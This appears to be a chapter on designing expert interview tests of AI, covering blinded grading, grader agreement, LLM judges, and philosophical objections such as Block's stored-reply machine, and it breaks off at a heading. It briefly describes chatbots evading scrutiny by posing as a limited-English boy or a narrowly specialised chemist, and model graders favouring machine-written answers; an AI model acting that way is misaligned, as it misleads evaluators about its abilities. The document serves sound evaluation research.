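These p-values appear too small. In the example, every labelling has an opposite that swaps right and wrong answers, so the six results must average exactly 50% (6 out of 12). Any set of balanced labels must also average 50%, but Golub and colleagues report an average accuracy of 48.8% for their shuffled labels.

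The likely cause is that both groups with solutions saw the same 90 human problems. The pool held 450 items, 180 human and 270 from GPT-5, counting versions with and without solutions separately. Shuffling labels across this pool would label only 40% of items human, although about half of what the evaluators saw was human. Since the evaluators answered "human" 56% of the time, the shuffled labels would agree with them in 0.56 × 0.4 + 0.44 × 0.6 = 48.8% of cases, which is the reported figure.

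If accuracy is compared with 50% instead, the p-value for all classifications rises from 0.014 to about 0.18, and the p-value for confident classifications with solutions rises from 0.0006 to about 0.02. Other results in the paper fit this explanation. The two long-prompt groups, whose combined pool was balanced, had an accuracy of 51.1% and a p-value of 0.140, while the two groups with solutions had almost the same accuracy and a p-value of 0.002. The p-values for the three groups separately were 0.105, 0.488 and 0.404. The evaluators' answers therefore provide at most weak evidence of a difference, and that evidence comes from one of several subsets that Golub and colleagues examined.

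### What a simple classifier found

The evidence of a difference in the problems themselves is much better. Golub and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to nine measurable features, such as the numbers of words, equations and sub-questions. On problems left out of the fitting, it separated the professors' work from GPT-5's with 70.0% accuracy for the long prompt and 66.7% for the short one. Such accuracy would almost never occur by chance with 180 problems in each comparison. The long prompt's warning about a hostile evaluator evidently did not help GPT-5 write more like a professor.

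The most consistent clue was the ratio of solution length to problem length, which averaged 2.27 for professors, 1.96 for the short prompt and 1.66 for the long one. Golub and colleagues take this to mean that professors demand more reasoning per word of setup, which would be a difference in content and perhaps in teaching value.

But solutions from all three sources were about the same length, roughly 300 words. The ratio differs mainly because GPT-5's problems were longer, averaging 188 words with the long prompt, against 149 for the professors' problems. This difference may have existed before the normaliser rewrote the problems, or the normaliser may have introduced it, since the long prompt had asked GPT-5 for 100 to 150 words. A word limit for the rewritten problems would help to separate these explanations. Golub and colleagues warn that better prompting could easily remove the clues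 their classifier used.

### What matching can take away

A solution anchored Golub's rewrites, but most interviews have no equivalent. Suppose the confederate writes, "It is almost always water. Only look at the ketone if a fresh bottle of solvent changes nothing." A normaliser that summarises and rewrites might produce, "Possible causes include moisture and the structure of the ketone." Nothing in the new version is false, but the chemist no longer learns which cause to check first or how common the confederate thinks each one is. A capable normaliser may also hide an error that the interviewer should have seen, for example by correcting two steps of a mechanism that the confederate had reversed.

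Before the test, organisers can check whether rewriting changes content by planting known errors in sample answers and counting how many remain afterwards. They can also have people compare originals with rewrites, as *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026) did. Its annotators checked 320 pairs of research ideas, and whoever settled their disagreements did not know how the versions had scored in the main experiment. In a live interview, the confederate is the best person to check her own answers, and she could approve each rewrite before it goes out.

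A style guide is gentler, but a rigid one may handicap the person more than the model. A model can easily follow eight rules, but a chemist with four minutes must spend some of that time counting words. The plain-text rule hinders her even more, since chemists usually explain a mechanism by drawing it. A practice session helps with the rules, and organisers could let both parties submit drawings that software redraws in one standard format.

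Sometimes the wording is part of the expertise. A good teacher picks the one comparison that clears up a student's confusion, and an experienced doctor knows how bluntly to describe a risk. A style guide that made both parties write the same kind of neutral paragraph would remove some of the skill that a test in these fields ought to measure. In such fields it would be better to leave the answers as they are, accept that the interviewer may recognise the model, and rely on a verdict about quality.

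Another option is to instruct the interviewer instead of changing the answers. *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (2026) includes experiments with instructions to probe substance and not to use questions of identity or surface style as evidence. This preserves the content of the answers, but a chemist who has noticed that X always gives exactly two reasons cannot forget that when told to.

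For most technical subjects, organisers can begin with a short style guide, automatic clean-up of typography and simultaneous release of answers. If readers who know language models but not the subject can still identify the model, a normaliser may be worth adding. Graders should then score the confederate's answers before and after rewriting. If rewriting lowers her scores more than the model's, the normaliser favours the model, and the organisers should use the original answers.

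## Grading the answers instead of guessing who wrote them

Organisers can withhold the parties' names without removing every clue that one of them is a model. A grader may still guess which answers came from the model, but the test doesn't depend on fooling her, because she judges only whose answers are better.

### Four possible results

Suppose 40 chemists each interview the model and a confederate, and each gives both verdicts at the end:

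| | Preferred the model's answers | Preferred the confederate's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Identified the model | 18 | 10 |
| Took the model for the human | 7 | 5 |

Of the 40 chemists, 28 correctly identified the model, a result that guessing would produce less than one time in a hundred, and 25 preferred the model's answers. If organisers recorded only the identifications, their report would be accurate, but it would mislead anyone who took it as a measure of the model's chemistry.

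Eighteen chemists identified the model and also preferred its answers. One of them might have asked how to remove triphenylphosphine oxide, a by-product that is notoriously hard to separate from the desired compound. Y recommends another round of chromatography. X recommends adding zinc chloride in ethanol, so that the by-product forms a solid she can filter off, and warns that this may fail if the desired compound binds zinc. She has never heard of the method and doubts that a colleague would know it offhand, so she names X as the machine, but she later tries the method. An identification test counts this against the model, even though she recognized it because its advice was better.

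Ten chemists identified the model and preferred the confederate. This may not mean that the model's answers were worse, because a chemist who recognised it in the first minute may have marked it down from then on. Seven took the model for the human and preferred it. Some of them may have assumed that the better chemist had to be the human, in which case their two judgements were not independent.

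The last five thought the model's answers were worse and concluded that it must be human. Cynthia Clay's interviewers reasoned similarly when they decided that nobody could know so much about Shakespeare. A test that recorded only which participant the interviewers thought was human would count these five interviews as successes for the model.

The interviewer can also misjudge the quality of an answer. If X tells her to weigh out 2.4 grams of a reagent when the correct amount is 4.2, she may not check the calculation during the interview. A second chemist with the transcript and a calculator would probably catch the error.

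### Patient-actors, physicians and AMIE

*Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues at Google, 2025) is the best-known blinded comparison based on conversation. It tested AMIE, a language model tuned for diagnostic conversations. Actors played patients in 159 scenarios from Canada, the United Kingdom and India. For each scenario, an actor consulted both AMIE and one of 20 primary care physicians by text chat, in random order. Specialist physicians then graded the consultations and the resulting diagnoses without knowing the source, and the actors rated how each consultation had gone.

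AMIE's diagnoses were more accurate than the physicians'. The specialists rated AMIE above the physicians on 30 of 32 measures, and the actors did so on 25 of 26.

In an expert interview test, the specialist asks the questions. In Tu and colleagues' study, AMIE and the physicians had to ask them, which tests whether they can find out what a patient has not thought to mention. AMIE was apparently no better at this than the physicians. Its diagnoses were about as accurate when based on transcripts of the physicians' consultations as when based on its own. Its advantage was therefore mostly in interpreting what the patient said.

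The text-chat format favoured AMIE, because physicians rarely diagnose strangers that way and might have done better in person. AMIE also wrote more, which may explain some of its higher ratings for communication. The results first appeared in January 2024, and Google has long since replaced the model tested. Palepu and colleagues tested a later version in *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (2025), using 100 scenarios that each ran over several visits. Specialists judged its management reasoning no worse than that of 21 primary care physicians.

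### Contracts professors and Gemini

A study from American law schools more closely resembles the expert interview test, with law professors writing the questions, supplying the human answers and doing the grading. Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026), in *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, recruited 16 professors who teach contract law from the same casebook. The professors submitted questions that first-year students might ask after class, and the researchers chose 40. One was whether someone who has promised $10,000 to the winner of a swimming race can revoke the offer when the swimmers are halfway.

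Each professor answered ten questions that other professors had written. Two Google systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, answered all 40. NotebookLM could consult the casebook. The professors then compared pairs of unlabelled answers, never including their own, and chose the one in each pair they would rather give to a student. They could not declare a tie, but they could flag an answer as harmful to learning.

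The professors made 2,918 comparisons, some of them between two models' answers, and clearly favoured the models over professors. Gemini won 76% of its comparisons with professors and NotebookLM won 75%. Each of the 16 judges preferred the models in at least 56% of cases. Gemini did almost as well on hypothetical cases (74%) as on questions about existing cases and statutes (77%), so memory alone does not explain its results.

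The result depended heavily on which human expert the models were compared with. The best professor won 51% of comparisons against the models, and the weakest won 3%. If Salinas and colleagues had recruited only the best professor, they would have reported a draw.

A grader can prefer the less bad of two bad answers, so harm flags add information that preferences can't. Judges flagged 3.5% of the models' answers as harmful and 12.1% of the professors'. One professor's rate was 39.75%, but without that person the professors' average would still be about 10%.

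Salinas and colleagues asked the professors to spend no more than three minutes writing each answer and to avoid research, as if a line of students were waiting. A professor who writes 90 words in that time is typing 30 words a minute with no pause to think. This is a fair imitation of office hours, and removing the 14 answers (of 153) that were on unfamiliar topics or had needed research made almost no difference. But the models beat professors' hurried work, and we can't tell from this study how they would compare with an answer that a professor had spent half an hour on.

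The judges also decided quickly in a trial run, taking about 45 seconds per choice, roughly the time needed to read two 90-word answers once.

The study also included no follow-up questions. Wally Boston, in *The Uncomfortable Lesson of "Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers"*, points out that a professor in a real conversation might diagnose the student's confusion or deliberately hold back a clean answer to make the student reason. The study did not test either skill or measure whether students learn more from the preferred answers. Julian Nyarko, who led it, says in Stanford Law School's *AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study* that he is not advocating wholesale adoption of AI tutors.

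### Finished work and conversation

Other tests ask for a finished piece of work. For *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals from 44 occupations turned their own work into tasks, such as producing a spreadsheet, a legal memo or a slide deck. The professionals averaged 14 years' experience, and a typical task had taken an expert about seven hours. Other experts in the same occupation then compared the model's work with the human's without being told which was which, and spent more than an hour on each comparison.

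In GDPval's original results, from October 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, winning or tying 47.6% of its comparisons. In updated results, the top model reached roughly 74%. Both figures count ties as wins, so two equally good experts would each score somewhat above 50%. OpenAI, which created GDPval, gave no GDPval score for its more recent GPT-6 Astra, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026).

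*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI on longer work. It uses 240 projects that freelancers had completed in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The median project had taken 11.5 hours. Three evaluators decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good as the freelancer's. The comparison is not blinded, because the evaluators see the freelancer's work marked as the reference.

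When the index appeared, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

Gemini 2.5 Pro was tested in both the contracts study and the original Remote Labor Index. In August 2025 professors preferred its short answers to their colleagues' three times out of four, and in the Index results published that October it completed 0.8% of the freelance projects. The two studies cover very different fields, so these results don't isolate the difference between conversation and work. But they do show that winning on 90-word answers can be a poor guide to how a model will do on projects that take days.

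An interview would rarely expose the kinds of early failures seen on the index. Evaluators found corrupted files in 17.6% of the AI deliverables and incomplete work in 35.7%. Failures included an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes, and several views of a house whose appearance changed from one picture to the next. In an interview, a model could still explain well why the views should match.

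Conversation tests skills that GDPval and the Remote Labor Index leave out. GDPval tasks state everything the model needs at the start, and the Remote Labor Index excludes projects that require talking to a client. Patwardhan and colleagues also tried GDPval prompts that were 42% as long and left out details such as where to find the data. GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context, which a good human professional would ask for. An interviewer can test for this by describing a problem incompletely and seeing whether the model or the human expert notices what is missing.

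The chemist could also combine the two methods by giving both parties a raw data file and a day to analyse it, then interviewing them about the result. Their answers would show whether each party can defend its analysis, and a separate grader could check the analysis itself.

### How often expert graders agree

GDPval's experts were experienced and took their time, but pairs who graded the same work agreed only 71% of the time, with Patwardhan and colleagues counting a tie against a win as half an agreement. Coin tosses would give about 50%. When other experts re-rated GPT-5 work that had lost to a human's, 23% of their ratings put GPT-5's version ahead.

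It is possible to estimate what 71% implies for a single grader. Suppose that one piece of work is always truly better, and that each grader picks it with probability q, independently of the others. Two graders agree when both are right or both are wrong:

q² + (1 − q)² = 0.71

This gives q ≈ 0.82, so one expert would pick the better work 82% of the time, and the majority of three experts would be right 92% of the time. The second figure optimistically assumes that the experts make errors independently. If an attractive layout swayed all three, adding a fourth expert wouldn't correct the bias.

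Graders' marks vary, as voters' preferences do. *SoK* (2026), a review of how people and models grade legal answers, describes an exercise in which 17 American law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. A single professor's grades had an intraclass correlation of 0.58 with the others', which means that roughly 58% of the variation in marks came from the essays and not from the graders. By the standard formula, averaging three professors' marks would raise the correlation to about 0.81 (3 × 0.58 / (1 + 2 × 0.58)).

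High agreement can also be uninformative. Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time on whether an AI deliverable was acceptable, but nearly all the deliverables were unacceptable. Two evaluators who each accepted 3% of deliverables at random would agree 94% of the time (0.97² + 0.03²). Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as the work improved. At a success rate of 41%, two evaluators who each accepted 41% at random would agree only 52% of the time, so measuring agreement again would be much more informative than the original measurement.

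The contracts study has a related problem. When two professors saw the same pair of answers, one by Gemini and one by a colleague, they made the same choice about 77% of the time on policy questions, 68% on cases and statutes, and 65% on the rest. Salinas and colleagues compare these rates with the lowest agreement that Gemini's share of the votes allows. They treat the excess as evidence that the professors apply a shared professional standard.

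That comparison could not have come out any other way, because no split of the votes gives less agreement than the minimum. Suppose four professors judge a pair and three choose Gemini. Three of the six possible pairings of professors agree, or 50%, and the minimum by the study's formula is also 50%. If the vote splits two and two, 33% of the pairings agree and the minimum is zero.

Two judges who each independently chose Gemini 76% of the time would agree in 0.76² + 0.24² = 63.5% of cases. Compared with this more demanding baseline, the professors agreed noticeably more often on policy questions and only slightly more often on the others. The wide spread in the professors' own win rates is better evidence of a shared standard, since judges with purely private tastes would not all have marked down the same colleagues.

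Boston has a different worry about agreement, which is that a model that reflects the profession's mainstream views may be excellent for clarification but bad for "intellectual edge". An expert with an unusual and correct view could lose a preference vote to a model that gives the standard one. Written reasons would help, because organisers could see whether graders had found an error or merely an unfamiliar approach.

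### Longer answers and better layout

Salinas and colleagues checked whether style could explain the models' success. They measured seven features of each answer, including length, reading ease, and how often it cited legal authority. They then used the differences between two answers to predict which one the judge would choose. Length had the strongest effect. An answer that was one standard deviation longer (on a logarithmic scale) had 1.9 times the odds of winning, which would raise a 50% chance of winning to 65%.

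Answers with higher clarity scores won less often. Clarity was measured by the Flesch score, which rises when sentences and words are short. The experts may have preferred answers that contained more law, which takes longer sentences and words.

The models won more often than the seven features together predicted. Salinas and colleagues conclude that the content of the answers probably explains part of the advantage. This is plausible, but the extra wins could also be partly due to style that the seven features miss, such as a confident opening or a smooth order of sentences.

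Stanford Law School says the researchers calibrated the models' answers to match the length of the human ones, but the match was only approximate. The prompt asked for 50 to 108 words, a range taken from sample answers that professors had submitted with their own questions. The human answers used in the comparison were written later, under the three-minute limit. Giving the humans and the models the same word limit, as a style guide does, would have left a smaller difference in length for the regression to correct.

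Layout may also sway graders. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* reports that in GDPval's original results Claude Opus 4.1 won 14% of plain-text tasks but 48% of those that called for slides, and suggests that presentation may have influenced the graders. Patwardhan and colleagues caution that the plain-text tasks came from different occupations. Their experiment with GPT-5 provides more direct evidence. A prompt that dealt mostly with formatting, and told the model to inspect its files as images before submitting them, raised its win rate by 5 percentage points. Better formatting may be a real improvement in a slide deck, but it would not make a chemist's advice better.

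### Graders who suspect a machine

None of these studies can show whether experts grade an answer differently when they think a machine wrote it. Salinas and colleagues did not ask their judges to guess the source, and warned them that praise such as "This is a great question!" was no clue, because many of the professors had written it too. In GDPval, OpenAI's models often used dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. Patwardhan and colleagues did not remove these clues, and they acknowledge that graders may have worked out which work came from a model.

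There is good evidence of such a bias among the general public. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (2024), Reis and colleagues showed 2,280 people identical medical advice under different labels. People rated the advice as less reliable and less empathetic when it was labelled as written by an AI. If law professors share this bias and often recognised Gemini, its true advantage was larger than 76% suggests, or smaller if they admire AI instead.

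In the 40 chemistry interviews, 18 of the 28 chemists who identified the model preferred it (64%), as did 7 of the 12 who did not (58%). These similar rates don't show that suspicion leaves grades unbiased, because some of the 18 identified the model by how good its answers were. The two groups therefore differ in what they saw as well as in what they believed. To measure the bias, organisers would have to assign the belief at random, as Reis and colleagues did by putting true and false labels on the same answers. The organisers would need to explain the deception afterwards and should keep those grades out of the main result.

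### Language models as graders

Experts are expensive, so researchers often have a language model do the grading. Patwardhan and colleagues built a grader from GPT-5 that agreed with human experts 66% of the time, only 5 percentage points less often than the experts agreed with each other. The grader agreed with experts less often on answers from capable OpenAI models, which fits other evidence that models favour answers like their own.

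Older models were worse graders. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), GPT-4o graded model-written answers to the exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal, using the official criteria and the correct analysis. It gave much higher scores than the human examining committee, especially for the use of legal provisions and the flow of the logic. In *Savaal* (2025), GPT-4o rated 420 quiz questions about doctoral dissertations and rarely gave a low mark. Extensive prompt engineering did not bring its ratings closer to the experts'.

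Salinas and colleagues had more success with Llama 4 Maverick, which matched the majority of the professors about as often as the most typical professor did. They then had it judge 42,652 further comparisons, and it ranked Claude Opus 4.7 first and every model above the human professors. Maverick's agreement with the majority is weaker evidence of good grading than it seems, because the professors usually preferred the model's answer to a colleague's. On those pairs, a grader that recognised machine-written prose and always chose it would also have agreed with the majority most of the time. A better check would measure Maverick's agreement on the pairs where most professors preferred their colleague's answer.

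Model graders can still be useful in an expert interview test for tasks such as checking arithmetic or finding references that do not exist. Using them to judge whether a model matches a human expert is harder to defend, because a bias towards machine-written answers would directly affect the result.

### Recording both verdicts

Most users want to know how good a model's answers are, and the quality verdict addresses that question. Some evidence also suggests that experts' preferences predict users' experience with a model. *StudentBench* (2026) compares AI tutors for a graduate admissions test. It found that students tended to dispute fewer of the answers from tutors whose practice problems experts preferred (a rank correlation of 0.77, across a small number of tutors). The disputes were not confirmed errors, but the students had no part in the experts' ratings.

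The identification verdict is still worth collecting because it shows how well the blinding worked, which readers need to know before trusting the grades. It can also point to differences that preferences alone don't show. If 30 chemists prefer X's answers but 25 of them identify X because it never says it is unsure, the organisers have learned something important about relying on X. Whether an interviewer's failure to identify the model is evidence of capability is a separate question.

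The expert should grade the quality of the answers before she guesses which party is the machine. A chemist who has just written "X is the machine" has a reason to grade X to match, and looking for tells distracts her from the chemistry. Grading first can also bias her guess, because she may assume that the party she preferred is human, or that it is the machine. But the guess matters less than the grades when the test is about expertise. She should not be able to change her grades once she has seen the second question.

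This works fully only once per interviewer, because after her first interview she knows the identification question is coming and will start looking for clues. Organisers could use each interviewer for a single interview, which is wasteful, or ask for all the identification verdicts at the end of the day, when she may have forgotten the early conversations. A better solution is to have the interviewer give a provisional verdict on quality, other chemists grade the transcript, and a third group, who do no grading, try to identify the model.

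Graders need to record more than a preference. *Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (2025) reproduces instructions for comparing an AI's script with a top candidate's in an Indian legal exam. Graders do not know which script is which. They mark each question out of its official maximum, giving partial credit for sound reasoning and deducting marks for false citations. For the chemistry interview, each grader could mark X and Y separately and flag any advice that would be dangerous or ruin the experiment before choosing which answers she would rather have received.

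Organisers can also test whether the order of grading and guessing matters by asking a random half of the transcript graders to guess who wrote the answers before grading them. If that half gives the model clearly lower marks, suspicion that a machine wrote the answers is affecting the grades, and the organisers should rely on the half who graded first.

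## What follows if the interviewer cannot tell

Suppose 40 chemists each interview the model and a confederate, and 20 of them correctly name the human. They could have done as well by tossing coins. It is tempting to conclude that the model knows organic chemistry as well as the confederate does, but so far the organisers have only learned something about the chemists. A conclusion about the model needs three premises:

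1. If the model were worse at organic chemistry than the confederate in any way that mattered, the interviewers would have noticed.
2. The interviewers' questions were a fair sample of organic chemistry.
3. The confederate has a good command of organic chemistry.
4. Therefore, the model has a good command of it too.

Shieber's example of comparing an object with a known metre has the same form. The comparison works only if the person measuring has good eyesight, compares both ends and starts with an accurate metre.

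If a premise is false, a model may pass and get credit for knowledge it lacks. Nor does a model's failure prove that it lacks the knowledge, because interviewers may have recognised it by something other than mistakes in chemistry.

### Credulous interviewers and evasive models

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block doubted that human interviewers are reliable enough for an argument like this. His example was ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that searches for keywords ranked by its programmer. "Father" outranks "everybody", so the reply to "My father is afraid of everybody" is a question about what else comes to mind when the user thinks of their father. If ELIZA finds no keyword, it goes back to an earlier sentence containing "my" or uses a stock reply. This was enough for the programmer's secretary to ask him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Block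 thought it silly to let the question of whether a machine thinks depend on how gullible people are.

The New Atlantis' *The Trouble with the Turing Test* describes a program in the first Loebner Prize contest, in 1991, that produced sentences more or less at random, including "It came from forest fires in West Virginia" at least six times. Two interviewers still thought it more likely to be human than Cynthia Clay, the Shakespeare enthusiast. Another accused it of being a person trying too hard to sound like a machine.

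Clay's interviews show that an interviewer's ignorance of the subject can lead to poor questions as well as a wrong verdict. One interviewer asked for her favourite play, and she chose *Pericles* because Shakespeare had been called in to rescue somebody else's awful script. He replied that he didn't understand and let the subject drop. A Shakespeare scholar would probably have asked which scenes she meant, and the answer would have been hard for a program to fake in 1991.

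Some programs succeed by lowering the interviewer's expectations. The chatbot Eugene Goostman posed as a 13-year-old boy with limited English. According to SelfAwarePatterns' *What does the Turing test really mean* (2014), it fooled 33% of its interviewers in five-minute conversations. A child with limited English would also misunderstand questions, so such mistakes didn't show that it was a machine. A model posing as a chemist could similarly claim to have worked only on polymers and decline to discuss anything else.

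A specialist interviewer is a good defence against ELIZA, because ELIZA could not name a reagent, and a rule against mentioning one's past removes the polymer chemist's excuse. The organisers should also count unanswered questions, because if X declines half of them, the interviewer may well be unable to tell whether X is human even though X has not shown that it can answer them.

### Clues that interviewers miss

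Even attentive interviewers can fail to tell the model from the human expert for two reasons. The answers may contain no information about who wrote them, in which case nobody could do better than guess, or they may contain plenty of information that the interviewers don't use. An ordinary Turing test gives the same result in both cases.

*Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment designed to separate the two. It used the Strange Stories test, which asks why characters in short social scenes say or do something, for example because they are joking or lying. Each interviewer read a story and two answers to the same question, one by a person and one by a GPT model. Half had to identify the AI's answer and half the human's. The 3,824 human interviewers came from Prolific and judged one pair each. GPT-4 and GPT-5 each judged the pairs that contained its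 own answers.

The experiment measured success with d′ (pronounced "d prime"), which separates the ability to tell two sources apart from a habit of choosing the first or second answer:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is how often interviewers choose the first answer when it is the one they are looking for, and F is how often they choose it when it isn't. The function z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, in standard deviations, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. If H is 65% and F is 35%, d′ is z(0.65) − z(0.35) = 0.385 − (−0.385) = 0.77. If H and F are equal, d′ is 0, even if interviewers strongly prefer the first answer. A negative d′ means they tend to pick the wrong answer.

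The percentages in the table show how often an interviewer with each d′ would be right if they had no preference for the first or second answer.

| Interviewers | Source of AI answers | d′ when looking for the AI | d′ when looking for the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | GPT-4 | 1.36 (75%) | 1.10 (71%) |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 0.79 (65%) | −1.11 (29%) |
| People | GPT-5 | 0.77 (65%) | 0.27 (55%) |
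| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 2.09 (85%) | 2.01 (84%) |

People found GPT-5 harder to identify than GPT-4, but GPT-5 easily recognised its own answers. Its true accuracy was probably closer to 90% than to 85%, because Zhao and colleagues calculated d′ for each pair of answers from only eight verdicts, and their adjustment for perfect scores limits d′ to about 2.56. GPT-4 had done badly because it tended to choose the longer answer whether it was asked to identify the AI or the human.

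The answers contained clues that a simple statistical classifier could use. With 12 features, such as length, punctuation and typing errors, it separated human answers from GPT-4's with 98.3% accuracy and from GPT-5's with 92.5%. GPT-5's answers had denser punctuation and fewer typing errors than people's, but were not noticeably longer. Human interviewers still relied heavily on length, which had been a good clue to GPT-4. People who used chatbots at least a few times a week relied more on punctuation and typing errors, and were better at identifying GPT-5's answers, but not the human's.

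These results count against the first premise. If 40 interviewers were right 55% of the time, they would give 22 correct verdicts, which nobody could distinguish from guessing. The organisers might then report that the model was indistinguishable from a human, although GPT-5 could distinguish the same answers almost every time.

However, Zhao and colleagues used only answers that had earned full marks, so the judges couldn't identify the AI by its mistakes, and the differences they missed were in style rather than understanding. A style guide or a normaliser would remove much of what the classifier detected. The task also had no interaction and used no subject experts, so it can't show how often a chemist who asks her own questions would overlook a difference in understanding of chemistry.

 

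The experiment also found that people's scores depended on the wording of the question. They scored 0.77 when asked to find the AI's answer and 0.27 when asked to find the human's, although these are logically the same task when there is one of each. Asking "Which is the human?" may therefore make the model look better than asking "Which is the machine?", so organisers should choose the wording before the test.

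### An experiment designed to find nothing

Hayes and Ford, in *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995), raise a more general objection to the first premise. Psychology students learn early not to design an experiment that succeeds by finding no difference, because a more careful search might have found one. By this argument, if a model passes, either it is intelligent or the interviewer didn't ask revealing enough questions. Nobody can list all the revealing questions in advance, so it is never clear when the interviewer has asked enough.

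No number of interviews will prove that a difference doesn't exist, but organisers can find out how large a difference their interviewers would notice. In some sessions, they could replace the new model with an older one that independent graders have marked 10 points below the confederate. Suppose the chemists identify the older model in 17 of 20 sessions but do no better than chance with the new one under the same style guide. Their failure with the new model is informative, because they have shown that they can detect a fairly small gap. If they can't identify the older model either, the new model's success is very little evidence that it matches the confederate.

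The control works only if the chemists recognise the older model by its chemistry. Their written reasons can help to check this. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, people's explanations were a moderately good match for the features that predicted their choices. GPT-5's explanations were less reliable. For example, they listed greater detail as a sign of AI, when in fact greater detail made GPT-5 more likely to choose "human". Organisers who use a model to look for leftover clues can therefore trust its verdicts more than its reasons.

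### Stored replies

The second premise is that good answers to the questions asked are evidence that the interviewee would answer other questions well. In Block's best-known example, this inference seems to succeed for a machine that understands nothing.

The machine's programmers list every conversation that someone could type in an hour and in which the machine's side makes sense. The list is extremely long but finite, because a typist can produce only a limited number of strings of letters in an hour. When the interviewer types sentence A, the machine finds all the listed conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. The interviewer types C, and the machine looks for conversations that begin with A, B and C. To keep the replies consistent, the programmers might write the machine's side as Block's Aunt Bertha would have said it.

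This machine would pass any one-hour test, yet Block concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster" because the programmers did all the thinking beforehand. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's brilliant games are evidence only of the grandmasters' ability.

Philosophers disagree about what follows. Block thought the fault lay in the machine's internal processes, but *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a published reply, argues that it lies in the machine's linguistic behaviour. For a test of chemical knowledge, whether the machine is intelligent matters less than whether its advice stays good, so a chemist could happily consult Aunt Bertha's machine for an hour if its answers were those of a chemist.

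Shieber accepts that Block's machine is conceivable but argues that nobody could build it. English carries about one bit per character, so there are roughly 2ⁿ plausible texts of n characters. Shieber estimates how much information the universe could hold by dividing it into the smallest regions that could store a bit, which gives at most 10¹⁸⁴ bits, and he rounds this up to 10²⁰⁰. The number of plausible texts exceeds that figure at about 670 characters, or 140 words, which takes less than a minute to say. A stricter physical limit of 10¹²⁰ bits reduces the length to about 400 characters.

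A chemist types far more than 140 words in an hour. Questions about chemistry are presumably more predictable than English in general, but even at half a bit per character, about 280 words, or ten questions of ordinary length, would be enough. A model that answers whatever she asks cannot be relying entirely on stored replies.

### From the questions asked to the rest of the field

The calculation rules out a machine with a stored reply to everything, but not one that happens to have good replies to the questions it was asked. Shieber relies on sampling to address that second case. If 75% of darts thrown at random at a board land in a red area, that area probably covers about 75% of the board. Similarly, suppose an interviewer tries k randomly chosen lines of questioning, and the machine handles more than 75% of them well. If it could handle no more than half of all possible lines, the chance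 of such a good result would be below e^(−k/16).

For 100 lines of questioning, Shieber's formula gives a probability of about 1 in 500. For 300, he reports 1 in 10 billion, but his formula gives about 1 in 140 million. This error doesn't affect his conclusion, because the formula only sets an upper limit, and the exact probability for 100 lines is already about 1 in 11 million.

The condition of random questions is harder to meet. A chemist asks about reactions she knows and finds interesting. If she never asks about toxicity, her interview is no evidence that the model gives safe advice about it. Organisers can reduce this problem by drawing topics at random from a list that covers the field and letting her write her own questions on each.

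Even a random sample of questions would often miss rare errors. If a model gives bad advice on 10% of questions, there is a 28% chance that a 12-question interview will include none of those questions (0.9¹²). If it gives bad advice on 2%, the chance is 78%. A confederate may make as many mistakes, but a model's rare errors may be ones no chemist would make, such as recommending a solvent that explodes with the reagent.

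Memorised answers are also a practical problem, although nobody can build Block's machine. A model that saw a textbook problem and its solution in training may be able to reproduce the solution without being able to solve a similar problem. The chemist can guard against this by using her own unpublished results and by asking follow-up questions that a memorised solution does little to answer, such as what would happen if the ketone had one more methyl group.

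An outsider who reads the transcript can't be sure she took these precautions. Shieber compares this to a "cooked demo", in which the person asking the questions keeps to topics the program handles well. The transcript of such a demo looks just like that of an honest test. If organisers ask other chemists to judge transcripts, they should document who chose the questions and show that the developer could not have seen them beforehand.

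### When the human expert is wrong too

The third premise can fail even if the confederate is well qualified. In October 2026, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* announced a study, published in *Science*, of a diagnostic system called MAI-DxO. The system simulates a panel of doctors who propose diagnoses, debate them and decide which tests are worth their cost. The system and the physicians it was compared with both worked through cases step by step.

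The Korean news report *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026) says that MAI-DxO was right on 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians were right on 36% when they could use textbooks and search the internet, and on 22% when they could not. On a separate set of emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

Suppose a different model had also diagnosed 36% of the hard cases correctly. An interviewer might well have been unable to tell it from a physician with a search engine. We could fairly say that the model had matched a physician, but not that it could diagnose these cases, since it would get nearly two thirds of them wrong. When the model and the physician both give a wrong diagnosis, the interviewer finds no difference between them, and this counts in the model's favour.

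The choice of physicians also matters. 박 reports an objection from the technology site TechCrunch that the physicians were internists and general practitioners, whereas hospitals give cases this hard to specialists or teams. A draw with such a team would be much stronger evidence of diagnostic ability. Whichever confederate the organisers choose, they need to have the quality of the human answers judged separately before they can claim more than a match.

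### Questions about human associations

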